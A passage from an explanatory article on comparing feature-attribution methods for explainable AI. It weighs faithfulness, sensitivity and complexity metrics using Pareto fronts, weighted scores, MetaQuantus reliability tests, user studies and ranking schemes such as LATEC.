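A Pareto front avoids this problem. A and B are on the front with or without D and E, because adding a dominated method can't remove other methods from it. But a front often doesn't identify a single best method, and it grows as evaluators add metrics. If 17 methods had unrelated scores, we would expect about 3.4 to be on the front with two metrics and 6.7 with three.

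An evaluator who needs a single winner can fix the scales and weights in advance. For example, the total could be average sensitivity plus $w$ times complexity. A scores $0.10 + 3w$ and B scores $0.50 + w$, so they tie at $w = 0.2$. B wins if reducing complexity by one nat is worth more than 0.2 of average sensitivity. D and E don't win at any positive value of $w$, and including them doesn't affect the choice between A and B.

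The weight is still a judgement, but at least readers can see it and disagree with it. A weighted total can also rule out a reasonable compromise just because of the units it uses for complexity. Consider a method C with scores (0.30, 2.2), which neither A nor B dominates. If the total uses nats, C can't rank first for any value of $w$. But if it uses the effective number of features, which is 20.1 for A, 9.0 for C and 2.7 for B, C ranks first when each effective feature adds 0.025 to the total.

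### Are the metrics reliable enough to rank anything?

No way of combining scores can help if the scores themselves are unreliable. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, introduced MetaQuantus, a framework for testing the metrics. They can't check whether a metric is accurate, because that would require the true explanations. Instead, they check whether it behaves sensibly when they change the input or the model:

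1. Make a minor change that leaves the predicted class the same, such as noise of up to 0.001 per pixel. The metric's scores should stay about the same, and so should its ranking of attribution methods.
2. Make a disruptive change that alters the predicted class, such as noise of up to 1 per pixel. The scores should now differ clearly, and they should get worse.
3. Repeat both steps with noise in the model's weights instead of the input.
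4. Give each of the four expected behaviours a score from 0 to 1, and average them.

A Wilcoxon signed-rank test is used to check whether two sets of scores differ. Its p-value is low when the scores shift consistently in one direction. For disruptive changes, the p-value is subtracted from 1 so that a higher value is always better.

They tested max sensitivity but not average sensitivity. The table gives results for ImageNet photographs, averaged over the input and weight tests. The last row is a deliberately useless metric that always returns the same scores, which they included as a check.

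| Metric | Minor change: similar scores | Minor change: same ranking | Disruption: different scores | Disruption: worse scores | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Gini sparseness | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Max sensitivity | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Useless constant metric | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Complexity does only slightly better overall than a metric that takes no information into account. Across four image datasets, the complexity category, which includes Gini sparseness, had the lowest average score of the five categories tested. The robustness category, which includes max sensitivity, had one of the two highest.

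However, the overall score makes complexity look less reliable than it is. Its 0.20 for similar scores means that minor noise shifts it in a consistent direction, but the Wilcoxon test can detect a shift too small to matter, and the ranking of methods never changed. Max sensitivity's 0.48 is also better than it looks, because p-values average 0.5 when there is no real difference.

The low scores for worsening after disruption are more informative. When Hedström and colleagues disrupted the input or the model, complexity worsened in only 17% of cases and max sensitivity in 23%. In one of the two tests, max sensitivity worsened in just 2% of cases, so the explanations nearly always looked at least as stable as before. Neither definition requires a damaged model to have unstable or diffuse explanations, so this isn't really a malfunction. But it confirms that neither metric shows whether an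 explanation reflects a working model, which is why the faithfulness requirement has to come first.

Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric may still measure the wrong thing, and they advise against relying on a single category of metric. Their experiments cover only images. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* applies the same idea to remote sensing. It tests the metrics first, then ranks attribution methods using only the most reliable ones. Complexity metrics also performed poorly there.

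Averages can also hide rare failures. In one of Pereira and colleagues' groups, feature ablation's average sensitivity never exceeded 0.862, but its max sensitivity reached 72.6. As with LIME, the two metrics probably used different noisy copies, but a reader who saw only the average would not know that some settings produce very large changes.

### Different tasks need different properties

Even with reliable metrics, no single balance between stability and sparsity suits everyone. Nofshin and colleagues tested this by giving people explanations with different properties and three kinds of task:

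- **Forward simulation:** predict the model's output for an input.
- **Counterfactual simulation:** predict whether the output would fall if one feature changed.
- **Forbidden features:** decide whether the model used a feature that it shouldn't have, such as gender.

The researchers first ran the study on simulated users. Each was a small decision tree, limited to two levels because people would struggle to learn more complicated rules in one session. The simulated users received explanations that were sparse, stable, both or neither, and otherwise as faithful as possible. The researchers then tested the simulation's predictions on real users.

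Faithfulness mattered most for forward simulation and forbidden features, while stability mattered for counterfactual simulation. The value of sparsity depended on how much information a user could handle. One kind of simulated user could add up only the two largest contributions, so it couldn't make full use of an explanation with many small attributions. The simulations predicted all of these patterns in real users.

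The function $f(x) = x + 0.3\sin(10x)$, which rises overall but has small waves, shows why stability can help with "what if" questions. At $x = 0.314$, its slope is −2, so the gradient suggests that increasing $x$ lowers the output. But increasing $x$ by 1 raises the output by 1.16. A more stable explanation that ignores the waves and gives the overall slope, 1, would correctly predict an increase, although it describes the function less accurately at that point.

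These results show that the properties can matter, but not how much they matter in ordinary use. Nofshin and colleagues deliberately chose functions with trade-offs, and they recommend choosing test questions on which the simulated users succeeded with the best explanation and failed with others. They also measured sparsity by counting non-zero attributions and stability with the local Lipschitz estimate, so their findings might not apply exactly to entropy and average sensitivity.

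Tadesse and colleagues use these findings to argue that users should set the balance themselves. They also cite a 2022 study by Colin and colleagues in which people trying to detect a model's biases did better with smooth explanations, which give similar features similar attributions, than with more faithful ones. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' 2026 study of fraud and loan reviews is also evidence against always preferring sparse explanations, since its sparsest explanations were less likely than average to be rated clear.

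The format of an explanation sometimes makes complexity irrelevant. A lender's notice that lists a fixed number of reasons without amounts is the same length whether the full explanation has 5 effective features or 50. For that notice, the lender should check whether the listed reasons change between similar applicants, which average sensitivity measures only indirectly.

### How existing rankings hold up

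Klein and colleagues designed LATEC's ranking scheme to avoid the problems of averaging normalised scores. They argue that an average over a few metrics depends too much on which metrics someone chose, that extreme scores distort it, and that it hides disagreement. Their scheme has four steps:

1. For each metric, standardise the scores and take the median over the inputs, separately for each combination of dataset and model.
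2. Average these medians for each attribution method.
3. Rank the methods on each metric.
4. For faithfulness, robustness and complexity separately, report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks.

The standard deviation is useful because it shows how much a method's rank varies across metrics. A method that ranks 5th on every metric is a very different choice from one that alternates between 1st and 9th, though both have the same mean rank. Klein and colleagues also tested whether metrics for the same criterion agreed more closely than random rankings would. On images, the metrics did so in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP and Expected Gradients, but in only about 27% of cases for Input × Gradient and DeepLIFT.

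LATEC keeps the three criteria separate, so a stable but useless method's poor faithfulness remains visible, but it doesn't exclude such a method. Because LATEC uses ranks, adding or removing a method can change the order of the others when the evaluator averages across metrics. Metrics that measure almost the same thing also each count separately, as happened with relative stability. The median doesn't reflect failures that affect fewer than half of the inputs, so a method could be very unstable on 24 of 50 inputs and still get a good score.

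*VARSHAP* (2025), which introduces a variance-based attribution method, borrows from LATEC but also combines all its metrics into one ranking. It uses three metrics each for faithfulness, robustness and complexity. A constant explanation with almost all its weight on one feature could come first on five of the nine: the three robustness metrics, complexity and Gini sparseness. If ten methods were ranked and all the metrics counted equally, its mean rank would be 5.0 even if it came last on the other four metrics, slightly better than the overall average of 5.5.

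The skill scores that Bommer and colleagues used for climate models compare each method with a random explanation instead of with the other methods, so adding D or E wouldn't change the scores of A and B. But averaging the skill scores would still involve a hidden weight. A would rank higher if the random explanation's complexity were more than five times its average sensitivity, and B would rank higher if it were less. Bommer and colleagues instead compare the methods on each property and recommend choosing a method to suit the research task.

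Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) report several metrics separately in *NObSP* rather than combining them, because they think no single metric is neutral across families of attribution methods. They also state each metric's bias where it matters. This avoids an arbitrary combined score, but it leaves readers to work out which methods are worth considering.

### A procedure for reporting both scores

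These arguments support using the two scores together in the following order:

1. **Define the task.** Decide who will use the explanations and for what, and choose a faithfulness metric that matches. Set the minimum faithfulness and any limits on the other scores before seeing results.
2. **Fix the settings.** Use the same model, inputs, radius, normalisation and grouping of features for every method, and give sampling methods enough samples.
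3. **Apply the faithfulness minimum.** Remove the methods that fail it.
4. **Report the scores separately.** Include the uncertainty in each score, and add max sensitivity and the effective number of features.
5. **Find the Pareto front.** Remove dominated methods, but don't treat tiny differences as real.
6. **Choose from the front.** Use the limits or weights from the first step. If there are none, report the whole front.

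Pereira and colleagues' averages show why tiny differences matter in the fifth step. LIME had an average sensitivity of 0.22 and a complexity of 3.29, while feature ablation had 0.23 and 2.16. Both are on the Pareto front, but LIME is there only because its average sensitivity is 0.01 lower. Unless that difference is larger than the uncertainty, feature ablation is the better choice on these two scores.

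The order of the steps matters too. If the evaluator removed dominated methods before checking faithfulness, an unfaithful method could eliminate a faithful one. For the four example methods, the front depends on which ones meet the minimum:

| Methods that meet the minimum | Pareto front |
|---|---|
| A, B, D and E | A and B |
| A, D and E | A and D |
| B, D and E | B and E |

D returns to the front if B is unfaithful, because only B dominated it. Likewise, E returns if A is unfaithful.

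Suppose all four methods meet the minimum, and each explanation's absolute attributions add up to 1. A has about 20 effective features and B has 2.7. If the lender is writing short explanations for applicants and has set a limit of 5 effective features, it should choose B. If applicants will use the explanations to work out the effect of changing something, and the lender has capped average sensitivity at 0.2, it should choose A. An auditor looking for forbidden features should choose whichever of the four is most faithful, even if it is D or E. If nobody has set a limit or a weight, A and B are both reasonable choices, and the scores don't determine which is better.
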